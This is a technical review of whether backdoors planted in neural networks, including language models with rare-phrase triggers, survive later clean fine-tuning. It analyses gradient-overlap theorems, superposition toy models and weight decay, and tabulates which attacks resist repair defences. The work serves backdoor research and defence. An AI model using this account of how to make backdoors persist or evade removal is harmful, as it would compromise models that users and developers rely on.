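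Stable relative influence is enough to identify which inputs a clean example affects most, but not to forecast ASR after thousands of steps. Su and Zhang's predictions of forgetting failed, which is a reason not to attempt such a forecast.

The score alone doesn't determine the change in ASR, which also depends on how probable the backdoor behaviour already is. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) tracks the probability π that a model's completion belongs to a chosen set, such as safe answers. To first order, an update's effect on this probability includes a factor of π(1 − π) at each position in the text. The paper studies alignment, but the set could also be the backdoor behaviour on triggered prompts, in which case the average of π is the expected ASR. The factor is 0.25 at π = 0.5 but about 0.01 at π = 0.99, so clean updates hardly change a nearly certain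 backdoor at first, whatever the overlap.

For a single yes-or-no response, an update that lowers the log-odds of the backdoor response by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27%, but only from 99% to 97%. A flat ASR curve early in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the clean data don't affect the backdoor, because the log-odds may still be falling steadily.

Huang, Chen and Dong also found that a behaviour can leave a trace in a model after returning to its old rate. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model towards a behaviour, then away from it until the model behaved like the original. In one run on safety data, the text from the first stage still had an average log-probability of −1.04 per token, compared with −1.38 in the original model. Models with more first-stage training also relearned the behaviour faster. These models had no triggers, but the results are another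 reason not to equate a low ASR with erasure.

### From pairs of inputs to whole datasets

Fine-tuning uses many clean examples, and a backdoor has to work on many triggered inputs. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extend the kernel calculation to this case. They collect the gradients φ(x) for each task, and these span a subspace of the space of all possible weight changes. If V_old and V_new are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the overlap matrix is

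O = V_oldᵀ V_new.

Its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. If the cosine of this angle is 1, the two tasks share a direction, and if the cosine is 0, every old gradient is orthogonal to every new one.

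Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs on the old task. For two tasks, they show in Theorem 1 that it equals the squared length of the product of the spread of the old gradients, the overlap matrix, and the new task's residuals rescaled by the spread of the new gradients. With one triggered and one clean unit vector, and no weight decay, this reduces to (r·s)². Forgetting in the first four rows of the table above would then be 0.16, 0.0025, 0.16 and 0.

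Squaring removes the sign, so the row in which clean training strengthened the backdoor scores the same as the one in which it switched the backdoor off. A large value means that the response to the trigger changed a lot, but not necessarily that ASR fell. The squared value still depends on the residual, and the paper notes that a model that already fits the new task has nothing to learn and so forgets nothing.

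A corollary replaces the overlap matrix with its largest cosine, which gives an upper bound on forgetting. The bound can be very loose. Suppose the clean data contain two orthogonal directions. One coincides with the trigger's gradient, and the model already fits it perfectly. The other has a residual of 0.5. The largest cosine is 1 and the bound is 0.25, but the backdoor does not change, because the model learns only in the second direction, which is orthogonal to the trigger's gradient. A better measure of overlap would count only the directions in which the model does not yet fit the clean data.

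The paper's experiment supports the general relationship but does not isolate the effect of overlap. Networks trained in turn on 15 rotated versions of a handwritten-digit dataset lost less accuracy on the first version when the largest value of the overlap matrix was smaller. However, the experiment compared training methods that remove different amounts of overlap from each update, so the methods could also differ in how well they learned the later tasks. The kernel stopped changing after the first task on a set of small photographs, as the theory assumes, but kept changing steadily on the digit datasets.

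### Theorems about backdoors

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, apply this theory to backdoors in image classifiers. They treat training on poisoned data as learning two tasks in sequence, because a network usually learns the backdoor within a few epochs (passes through the data) and the clean task much more slowly. To check this, they also trained a network in two separate stages, with 10 epochs on poisoned data and then 100 on clean images alone. Its ASR stayed at 100% in the second stage, while its accuracy rose from 73% to 91%.

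#### Theorem 3.4: survival under orthogonality

Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage. Zhang and colleagues assume that for every triggered input x_b, the gradient of the output at θ_b is orthogonal to the total change θ_c − θ_b. From this they conclude, in Theorem 3.4, that clean training does not change the output on triggered inputs.

The one-line proof is that the change in the linearised network's output is φ(x_b) · (θ_c − θ_b), which the assumption sets to zero. The theorem therefore restates its assumption and gives no independent reason to expect backdoors to survive. Orthogonal gradient descent can enforce the condition by removing the component of each update that would affect stored old examples. Someone fine-tuning a model without knowing about the backdoor has no triggered examples to store, so in ordinary training the condition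 would have to hold without being enforced.

Whether it does is an empirical question, and the measured angles are only roughly 90 degrees. Zhang and colleagues count about 70 degrees as orthogonal. The cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34. In the two-input example, with a residual of 0.5, that overlap would shift the triggered score by 0.17, more than half of its starting value.

#### Theorem 3.6 and Lemma 3.7: a bound on the damage

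Theorem 3.6 drops exact orthogonality. Let the backdoor risk be the average squared error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's target. Then

risk after clean training ≤ 2 × (risk before) + 2 × (average squared shift),

where the shift is the change that clean training causes in the output for a triggered input. This follows from the general fact that (u + v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v². Lemma 3.7 then bounds the shift. Let Φ_c and Φ_b be matrices whose columns are the gradients φ(x) for the clean and the triggered inputs, let ỹ be the list of clean residuals, and let n_b be the number of triggered inputs. The lemma is

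average squared shift ≤ (1/n_b) × ‖(Φ_cᵀΦ_c)⁻¹‖² × ‖ỹ‖² × ‖Φ_cᵀΦ_b‖².

The last factor is the overlap between clean and triggered gradients. With one clean and one triggered unit vector, the right-hand side is r²s².

If the right-hand side is small, the backdoor survives, but a large value leaves the outcome open because the bound only limits how high the risk can go. Suppose the attacker's target is 1 and the triggered output is 0.6, so the risk is 0.16. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.8, clean training raises the output to 1.0 and the risk falls to zero, so the backdoor works perfectly. With s = −0.8, the output drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.64, so the backdoor is nearly gone. The bound is 0.64 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also take a large overlap to mean that clean training mitigates the backdoor, but their theorem does not support this.

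Fine-tuning can disturb a backdoor even when its trigger barely overlaps any single clean input, because the first norm in the lemma grows very large when the clean data include nearly identical inputs. Suppose the gradients of two clean inputs have a cosine of 0.99, and fine-tuning has to raise the output for one by 0.5 and lower it for the other by 0.5. The weights must then move a long way along the small difference between the two gradients. A trigger whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with that difference overlaps each clean input by only 0.007, yet its output shifts by 0.7. Gradient descent learns to separate the two inputs about 200 times more slowly than it learns what they have in common, so a short fine-tuning run might stop long before this shift appeared.

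#### The residual is not a constant

Zhang and colleagues treat everything in the bound except the overlap as constant. This is reasonable when comparing triggers on the same network and clean data, but the residual ỹ differs greatly between situations. In their two-stage setup, clean training starts from a network that has barely learned the clean task, so the residuals are large. For a finished model that already fits the clean data, the residuals are near zero, so the bound is small at any overlap.

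The paper also describes the residual r as a measure of task similarity that is zero for orthogonal tasks. This does not follow from its definition, which is the correct clean output minus the backdoored network's output. The network can be badly wrong on a clean example whose gradient is orthogonal to the trigger's. In that case s is zero, so the backdoor survives however large r is.

#### Does the algebra fit a large network?

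The analysis assumes an overparameterised network, one with more weights than training examples, because the linear approximation works best for such networks. But the formula for the shift in Lemma 3.5, on which the later results depend, inverts the matrix Φ_cΦ_cᵀ. This matrix has one row and one column per weight, and, counting one output per example for simplicity, it is invertible only if there are at least as many examples as weights. The main experiments don't meet this condition, because ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and its training set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 images. Lemma 3.7 also assumes that Φ_c itself is invertible, which would require exactly as many examples as weights.

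Assuming that Φ_cΦ_cᵀ is invertible would also exclude the most interesting case, in which the trigger's gradient is orthogonal to every clean gradient. If the matrix were invertible, the clean gradients would span weight space, and no nonzero gradient could be orthogonal to all of them. The case is possible only when the network has more weights than there are linearly independent clean gradients.

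Fortunately, the bound does not need the assumption. The final formula contains only Φ_cᵀΦ_c, which has one row and one column per clean example and can be invertible in an overparameterised network. Many settings of the weights then fit the clean data, and gradient descent on the linearised network finds the one closest to the starting weights, because every step is a combination of clean gradients. The resulting shift for a triggered input is

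φ(x_b)ᵀ Φ_c (Φ_cᵀΦ_c)⁻¹ ỹ.

Doan and colleagues use this form in their proof, with an added weight-decay term. Substituting it into Zhang and colleagues' argument gives the same bound as Lemma 3.7, provided that no clean gradient is an exact combination of the others.

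## Toy models of superposition and forgetting

The bound on how much clean training can damage the backdoor is small only if the trigger's gradient is nearly orthogonal to the clean gradients. The algebra gives no reason to expect this, but superposition might.

A trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" almost never occurs in clean text. In a network with superposition, its feature should therefore get a direction nearly orthogonal to those of clean features. Training on clean data moves the weights along directions that clean inputs activate, so it should barely change the response to the trigger.

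Toy models can test this argument because the experimenter chooses the features and knows where the network represents them. They support part of it, but the backdoor seems to survive mostly because the trigger's feature is inactive on clean data. A small overlap between feature directions protects it much less.

### How much room a rare feature gets

The networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and reconstruct the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training balances the benefit of storing a feature against the interference it causes. When only one feature is active, negative interference adds no error because ReLU sets it to zero, and a negative bias b also removes small positive interference.

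How much of a dimension does a feature have to itself? Elhage and colleagues call this its dimensionality, and Masip and colleagues call the same quantity allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

where φᵢ is the vector for feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others and 1/2 for each of two features that point in opposite directions. In the pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the remaining two, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 0.4. A network that does not store a feature gives it a capacity of 0.

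Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon rarer than the others. The other four features' directions moved towards it, leaving it less room. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. The larger toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* followed a similar pattern. Frequent features had long vectors with typical cosines of about 1/√m in a layer of m dimensions, while rarer features had shorter vectors that overlapped more.

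For a backdoor, though, the geometry depends on how often the trigger appears during poisoned training. Khilar's phrase appeared in one example in eight and decided the answer whenever it appeared, so encoding it well would have reduced the training loss. The phrase became rare only afterwards. By contrast, the toy models suggest that a trigger in a tiny fraction of the pretraining data would get a direction that overlaps with those of other features, or no direction at all.

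The geometry also depends on which features occur together. Features that often appeared together tended to get orthogonal directions, and features that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. If "Quartz ledger:" appears only before questions about capitals, its direction might be orthogonal to the features of those questions and opposite to some feature of computer code. Clean fine-tuning on code would then have a large negative overlap with the trigger. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their toy model, but the model still shows that superposition does not always make a rare feature orthogonal to all the others.

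### The feature-reader model

Masip and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and asked what happens to feature vectors when a network learns a second task. In their model, an input is a list of known feature activations fᵢ, which are never negative. The network adds up the feature vectors, each weighted by its activation, and a readout vector w turns the sum into a prediction:

ŷ = w · (f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …).

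Gradient descent trains both the feature vectors and the readout to bring ŷ close to the correct value y. Each new task has its own readout.

Three quantities determine the update. The contribution βᵢ is the average of y·fᵢ, which measures how well feature i predicts the answer. The alignment γᵢ = w · φᵢ measures how strongly the readout relies on the feature. The co-activation Σᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ. For one step on the new task, the expected changes are

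Δφᵢ = −η eᵢ w and Δw = −η (e₁φ₁ + e₂φ₂ + …), with eᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼΣᵢⱼ − βᵢ.

The term eᵢ is the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ, the model's error on an input multiplied by how active the feature is on that input.

In the best case, the feature is inactive throughout the new data, so eᵢ is exactly zero and φᵢ receives no gradient and does not move. This holds at any angle between φᵢ and the other feature vectors, whether φᵢ overlaps with many of them or has a dimension to itself.

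The term is largest when the feature is often active alongside others that the readout relies on, but now counts towards the opposite answer. Masip and colleagues present this as the worst case. If a feature is active but does not help predict the new answers, training does not favor preserving it.

An active feature has fewer directions in which to avoid the readouts when there are more of them. Each readout pulls or pushes feature vectors along its own direction. With one readout in m dimensions, a feature vector can avoid that direction by lying anywhere in the remaining m − 1 dimensions. With p independent readouts, only m − p dimensions remain. The output layer of a language model has a readout for each of tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so there is probably no direction in which an active feature avoids them all.

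#### The readout that the backdoor shares

The best case protects the feature vector, which is only half of what a backdoor needs. In the feature-reader model the old task's readout stops changing when the new task begins, but a backdoored model uses the same output layer for both kinds of input. Applying the second update equation to a shared readout gives the change in how strongly it reads an inactive trigger feature t:

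Δγₜ = φₜ · Δw = −η Σᵢ eᵢ(φᵢ · φₜ),

where the sum runs over the features that are active in the clean data. This is where superposition matters. The trigger's vector stays put, but the readout moves along the clean feature vectors, and any overlap between them and φₜ changes the trigger's effect on the output.

Masip and colleagues also worked out how feature vectors change when tasks share their readouts. In this case, training on new classes lowers the scores of old classes that no longer appear, which adds a suppressive term to the update for each active feature. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, this term is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the old class on new data. A backdoor response that has almost no probability on clean inputs, such as sending credentials to an outside server, would therefore receive little direct suppression.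 Khilar's backdoor is more exposed to this suppression because its response is the user's wrong guess, which may also be a plausible answer on clean prompts.

### What the simulations found

Masip and colleagues tested the predictions with a model that stored 80 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it on five tasks in turn, with each feature inactive in 90% of the inputs. They varied how many features the tasks shared and whether shared features contributed to the answers in the same way across tasks. They measured forgetting as the average fraction of performance on old tasks that the model lost.

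With no shared features, forgetting was close to zero, as predicted, despite four features for every dimension. With all features shared, it depended on their contributions:

| Contribution of shared features to the new task | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| Opposite to before | 0.33 |
| Unrelated to before | 0.36 |
| Same as before | 0.21 |

Features did slightly worse when they stayed active but stopped being informative than they did in the conflict case. If the same holds for backdoors, clean data that keeps activating a trigger feature could damage it even if no example contradicts the backdoor.

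The loss in the last row is 0.21 even though the tasks agree completely. Training a new readout on the same features removed almost all of this loss, because the feature vectors had grown longer during the later tasks and the old readout overestimated them. When the contributions were opposite, a loss of 0.16 remained even with a new readout. The feature vectors had grown in this case too, but training had also rearranged the features so that some of their interference no longer cancelled out.

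Adding layers made forgetting worse, and even tasks with no features in common began to interfere. This may be because all features share the later layers. With two linear layers, a feature's final vector is W₂ times its first-layer vector. An inactive feature's column in the first matrix gets no gradient, but active features update W₂. This changes the inactive feature's final vector unless its first-layer vector is orthogonal to those of the active features. The extra layers in these experiments had no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them. A nonlinearity could have blocked some of the interference, so the result may exaggerate the problem for real networks.

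#### A Vision Transformer

Masip and colleagues then studied a small but real image classifier, a six-layer Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output head for each task. To follow features from one task to the next, they used a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features from several versions of a network and gives each version its own vector for every feature. They tracked the five most important features of each task.

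Accuracy on old tasks fell, but the features' overlap with one another in the last layer hardly changed. Forgetting was instead accompanied by fading, in which the feature vectors got shorter, and misalignment, in which the old readout no longer picked the features up as it had. To separate the two, the researchers built new classifier heads from the current feature vectors, weighted by each feature's original importance. If the vectors had only rotated, the new heads should have restored accuracy. They restored it for the first task but barely helped the others, which suggests fading. Weight decay cannot have caused the fading, because the researchers had set it to zero.

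The important features stayed active throughout all five tasks while their contributions changed, so the case study covers only the vulnerable situation, not the protected one. When the researchers repeated it with one output head for all ten classes, which is closer to a backdoored model, the vectors faded less and overlap became more of a problem. The crosscoder also had only 192 features for 128 dimensions, so it would have missed much of the crowding that a larger dictionary might reveal. I would not rely on the finding that overlap mattered less than fading when predicting what happens to a backdoor.

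### Weak features in crowded directions

A second study, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026), treats strength and overlap separately. In its synthetic data, a fixed random network turns lists of features into signals, and a fixed rule assigns their labels. A trainable encoder compresses the signals, and a classifier predicts the labels. In two of the settings, the encoder had to fit 50 features into nine or five dimensions. Each task used its own set of features.

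Because the features are known, the researchers could activate one at a time and record the encoder's output, wᵢ. They defined the feature's strength R as the length of this vector. Its superposition S is the sum of the squared projections of all the other feature vectors onto its direction. In these terms, allocated capacity is

C = R²/(R² + S).

If S = 1, a feature with strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8 and one with strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. Two features can therefore have the same amount of overlap but differ greatly in how cleanly later layers can read them.

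Wasilewski and colleagues measured forgetting as the rate at which R falls, and fitted an equation that predicts this rate from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared. R fell fastest in weak features with high superposition. For strong features, more overlap made little difference and occasionally seemed to reduce forgetting. Features became more stable with time. Rarer features had more overlap but tended to be stronger.

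This fits the evidence from language models that forgetting can depend more on how firmly a model learned something than on how similar it is to the new data. It also suggests that matching backdoors by initial ASR is not enough to compare their overlap fairly, because two triggers can both have an ASR of 100% while one has a much stronger internal feature. The trigger with the weaker feature would be more likely to fade.

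The study's design limits how well the finding generalizes. The network kept training on a sample of old examples (replay), so the old features kept receiving gradients that helped maintain them. Clean fine-tuning does not replay triggered examples. The study also does not link a fall in R to a fall in accuracy, and some terms of the fitted equation changed between runs, although the signs of the main effects did not.

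### Small cosines add up

The shielding argument only works if a trigger that has a small cosine with each clean feature also has little overlap with the clean data as a whole. When many features share few dimensions, the total overlap can be large even though each cosine is small.

A layer's gradient is its error signal multiplied by its input. Every step of plain gradient descent therefore stays within the span of the inputs, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding and scaling them, as Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) explain in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. If a trigger's activation vector is orthogonal to this whole span, clean training cannot change the layer's response to it. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) proves the matching result for methods that protect old tasks by removing from each update any component in the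 old tasks' subspace. Clean training can still change the response to a trigger vector that is only nearly orthogonal to each clean vector individually.

In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a trigger that points in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any one random clean direction, since 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. The squared cosine averages only 1/1,000, but 900 clean directions span 900 of the 1,000 dimensions, so on average 90% of the trigger's squared length lies in their span. Clean training can change the response to all of that part.

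How far it does so depends on the errors. Suppose that the layer has one linear output and that training fits every clean direction exactly, starting from independent errors with a typical size of 1. The shift in the trigger's output is then roughly √(n/(999 − n)) for n clean directions:

| Random clean directions | Share of the trigger's squared length in their span | Typical shift in the trigger's output |
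|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 900 | 90% | 3.0 |

The typical cosine between the trigger and a clean direction is 0.03 in every row. The shift of 3.0 is larger than the errors because some combinations of 900 random directions in 1,000 dimensions nearly cancel, and fitting those takes large weights. Fitting them would also take a long time, since gradient descent learns the slowest combination more than 1,000 times more slowly than the fastest. But if the errors have equal size and random signs, even a single step on all 900 directions moves the trigger's output about 95% as far as a step on the trigger itself with an error of the same size, and about 23 times as far if the signs all push the output the same way.

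Real activations are not random, and Saha and colleagues rely on this when they summarise a task by the few directions that carry most of its activity. If clean activations are concentrated in 50 directions of a 1,000-dimensional layer, a random trigger direction could lie mostly outside the span of those 50, which fine-tuning changes quickly, while a trigger with an ordinary meaning could lie mostly inside it. The average pairwise cosine would not distinguish these cases, so a study of shielding should report how much of the trigger's direction lies in the clean span, giving more weight to the directions that clean data use most.

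Training on clean data with Adam can change a trigger's output even when the trigger is exactly orthogonal to the clean inputs. The span result holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. For example, the clean input (1, 0.1) is orthogonal to the trigger (0.1, −1). Plain gradient descent on the clean input changes the weights in proportion to (1, 0.1), so the trigger's output stays the same. Adam's first step changes them in proportion to (1, 1), so the trigger's output changes by 0.9 times the learning rate.

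### Inactive features and nearly orthogonal ones

A feature that is off on clean data and one that is nearly orthogonal to clean features can look alike, because both give small readings on clean inputs, but they behave differently in training. If a neuron's output is exactly zero, the weights leading out of it get no gradient, so Adam has nothing to rescale. A small but nonzero output gives those weights small gradients, which can accumulate over many examples.

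Real networks can use a threshold to turn a small overlap into zero overlap. For example, a neuron could detect the trigger by projecting the layer's activations onto the trigger's direction, subtracting 0.5 and replacing a negative result with zero. The trigger gives a projection of 1, so the neuron fires. A clean input might have 25 active features, each with a strength of 1 and a cosine of about ±0.03 with the trigger's direction. Their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about ±0.16, so the neuron stays off, and the weights into and out of it receive no gradient from that input.

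Superposition may therefore protect a backdoor indirectly. Small cosines keep the interference on each input below the threshold, where the gradient is zero. The 900 clean directions of the previous example do much less harm to this neuron because only a few of them are active at once. The harm depends on the largest total interference on any single input. With random directions, about one clean input in 1,300 would still cross a threshold of 0.5, which is often enough to matter in a long fine-tuning run. At a threshold of 0.7, only about one in 200,000 would.

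Clean training can damage a backdoor even if its trigger detector is inactive on clean data. It can change the earlier layers that supply the detector's input, or lower the score that the trigger adds to. The detector may also feed into components that are regularly active on clean data. For example, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that a language-switching trigger activates components the model already has.

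### Weight decay on unused features

Weight decay shrinks a weight whether or not the data use it. Clean training keeps restoring the weights that clean inputs need, but not those that serve only the trigger.

With AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. An unused weight loses most of its value over about 1/(ηλ) steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ in language-model training. At a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001, that takes a million steps, and 3,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.3%. At a pretraining rate of 0.0003, it takes about 33,000 steps, and 100,000 steps would remove 95% of the weight. Weight decay can therefore hardly explain why a backdoor fades during ordinary fine-tuning, but it could erase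 one during long continued pretraining.

Older training code often adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss instead. With Adam, this can shrink unused weights far faster, because the penalty is their only source of gradient and Adam scales small gradients up to a normal step. At the same learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 could shrink to almost nothing in a few thousand steps. Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and nominally the same decay could therefore have very different effects on a dormant trigger.

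Experiments on other kinds of forgetting show that weight decay matters, though none isolates an unused feature. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter language model on benchmark questions repeated 144 times, then continued training on fresh text with four decay settings. The model forgot the questions faster with higher decay. At every setting it forgot them faster than decay alone would predict, and it also forgot them without decay. This is expected because benchmark questions share vocabulary and grammar with the new text, so ordinary gradient updates also contribute to forgetting. Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings might behave differently, and a rare-token trigger is much like a random string.

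*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a closer parallel. Its networks learned to reproduce an image and then trained on only part of it. A penalty on squared weights during the second stage increased forgetting of the rest. The paper's likely explanation is that the easiest way to shrink the weights was to give up accuracy on the part of the image that no longer affected the loss. *Learning to Forget* (2026) makes the related criticism that ordinary weight decay applies one rate to every parameter, including those that hold knowledge worth keeping.

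Strong weight decay during the original training might prevent a network from ever assigning a direction to a rare backdoor trigger. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, strong decay made the network store only the most frequent features.

### An experiment with a trigger

Masip and colleagues tracked features from one task to the next, as did Wasilewski and colleagues. Neither group's experiments included a backdoor, in which an added feature switches the output on otherwise ordinary inputs. Applying their results to backdoors is therefore an inference, which a fairly small experiment could test.

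One could add a trigger feature to the toy model of Masip and colleagues, which has 80 features and 20 dimensions. The trigger would reverse the correct output whenever it is active. The network would first learn clean and triggered examples together, with one shared readout. It would then train on clean examples whose correct outputs differ somewhat from those in the first stage, so that it still has some error to learn from. The experimenter would vary how often the trigger feature, or a weak version of it, is active in the clean data. Independently, the experimenter would vary how much of the trigger's direction lies in the span of the clean features, by fixing its vector in advance. All networks would need to start the second stage with the same backdoor strength and the same error on the clean data.

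Each run should be repeated with and without a threshold on the trigger's detector. If near-orthogonality protects the backdoor, ASR should fall faster as more of the trigger's direction enters the clean span, even when the feature is never active on clean inputs and the threshold is in place. If inactivity protects it, that overlap should have little effect until clean inputs start to cross the threshold, and removing the threshold should make the backdoor fragile. Training a new readout at the end would show whether a lost backdoor was gone from the network or the output layer had only stopped using it.

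The same comparison could be made in a small language model, using several triggers that start at the same ASR and the same log-odds. Before fine-tuning, the experiment would measure how often clean text activates each trigger's detector and how much of the trigger's direction lies in the heavily used part of the clean span. Fine-tuning without weight decay would then show which measurement better predicts the fall in ASR. A second run with weight decay would show how much a dormant trigger weakens from disuse alone.

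## Gradient angles and backdoor survival in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues published what appear to be the earliest direct measurements of gradient overlap in backdoored networks, alongside their theorems. They tested 14 attacks and 12 defences on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In theory, a backdoor survives clean training if its gradient is orthogonal to the clean-data gradient, and their results for plain clean training were consistent with this. But the backdoors with the most overlap were the hardest to remove deliberately, which seems to contradict that finding.

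### How the angle is computed

Zhang and colleagues take two random batches of 1,024 images, one clean and one triggered. For each batch, they compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to all the network's weights. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages and convert it to an angle. An angle of 90° means no gradient overlap, and a smaller angle means more overlap.

The condition in their theorem applies to every triggered input throughout clean training, but the measured angle compares two averages at one moment, so conflicts between individual images can cancel out. The angle also leaves out the lengths of the gradients, which determine how much effect a clean training step has.

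### Clean training after the backdoor

In the two-stage test described earlier, ASR for BadNets, an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, stayed at 100% through 100 epochs of clean training. The gradient angle was 70.7° after the poisoned stage and 72.6° after the clean stage. When the network trained on the poisoned mixture throughout, the angle rose from 72.4° to 78.8°.

The cosine of 72.6° is 0.30, whereas two random directions in a network with 11 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. The clean errors were also large at first. Near-orthogonality alone therefore doesn't explain well why the backdoor lost nothing in 100 epochs.

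Clean training may instead have helped maintain the backdoor. If the backdoor gradient uses the attacker's label, as the term "backdoor task" implies, a small training step on clean data lowers the backdoor loss whenever the angle between the two gradients is below 90°, because the cosine is then positive. Repeating the test with attacks at much smaller angles could distinguish this explanation from protection by orthogonality. There should be more forgetting at those angles if orthogonality protects the backdoor, and less if positive overlap maintains it. The paper reports the two-stage test only for BadNets.

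### Thirteen attacks, none of them orthogonal

The table gives the angle for 13 of the attacks on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs of ordinary poisoned training, and the cosine computed from it. The last four columns give the ASR after each of four repair methods. Before repair, ASR was at least 94% for every attack.

| Attack | Angle | Cosine | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
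| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.19 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| TrojanNN | 75.2° | 0.25 | 1.9% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Dynamic | 73.8° | 0.28 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Lira | 72.8° | 0.30 | 60.4% | 100.0% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Blend | 72.6° | 0.30 | 5.9% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.31 | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Input-aware | 70.7° | 0.33 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Invisible | 70.0° | 0.34 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
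| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.42 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| DFST | 64.5° | 0.43 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Instagram | 62.4° | 0.46 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 0.48 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.73 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

Even BadNets, the closest to orthogonal, has a cosine of 0.19. Composite, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, has by far the most overlap. A network with no backdoor had an angle of 42.3° on the same measure. If that figure compares two batches of ordinary images, the gradient for Composite is about as similar to a clean gradient as the gradients of two clean batches are to each other.

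Every cosine is positive, which is odd because without weight decay the two gradients should point in opposite directions once poisoned training has converged. Weight decay might explain this, because it keeps the weights smaller than training on either loss alone would make them. Both gradients would then have a component in the direction that enlarges the weights, and part of the measured overlap would be unrelated to the trigger.

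The angle also depends on the network. With the BadNets trigger, it was 59.7° in a network with four convolutional layers and 76.2° in one with eight. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that never outputs exactly zero, reduced the angle in ResNet-18 from 78.8° to 47.1°. This fits the argument from the toy models that a threshold can turn a small overlap into none, because softplus neurons are never fully inactive on clean images. The softplus network was also less accurate (87% against 94%), so the change in activation function may not fully explain the smaller angle.

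### Why overlap can make a backdoor harder to remove

Four of the 12 defences are meant to repair the network, while the others look for signs of a backdoor in the model or its data. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. ANP deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then uses distillation to train the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. SEAM trains the network on wrongly labelled images until it forgets both the clean task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the clean task.

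Reflection and Composite, the attacks with the smallest angles, kept ASRs of at least 27% and 52% respectively after every repair, while BadNets never kept more than 4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are weakest against attacks with low orthogonality, although their own reading of the theory would suggest the opposite.

The most likely way to reconcile these results is that a backdoor separate from the clean task is more likely to survive ordinary training but easier to remove deliberately. If a trigger's neurons are inactive on clean images, clean training leaves them unchanged, but fine-pruning deletes them because they are inactive. If the backdoor uses neurons that are also needed for clean images, deleting them would reduce the network's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that NAD and SEAM can more easily keep useful features and discard the rest when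 the two are distinct.

Work on detection supports part of this account. Some backdoor detectors search for the input that pushes a network most strongly towards each class, and they can miss a backdoor that is weak compared with the class's own features. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) made several of these detectors more sensitive by penalising search directions that resemble those features. In their simplified linear model, a search restricted to directions orthogonal to the class's features finds nothing for a clean class. For the target class, it finds the part of the trigger that the class's own images do not share, so it would miss a backdoor with no such part.

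The reconciliation is less convincing for repairs that consist largely of clean training. NAD uses only clean images, yet it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.9%, while 100 epochs of plain clean training left it at 100%. Neither procedure includes the trigger in training, so the difference must come from how the network was trained, for example from the learning rate or the attention matching.

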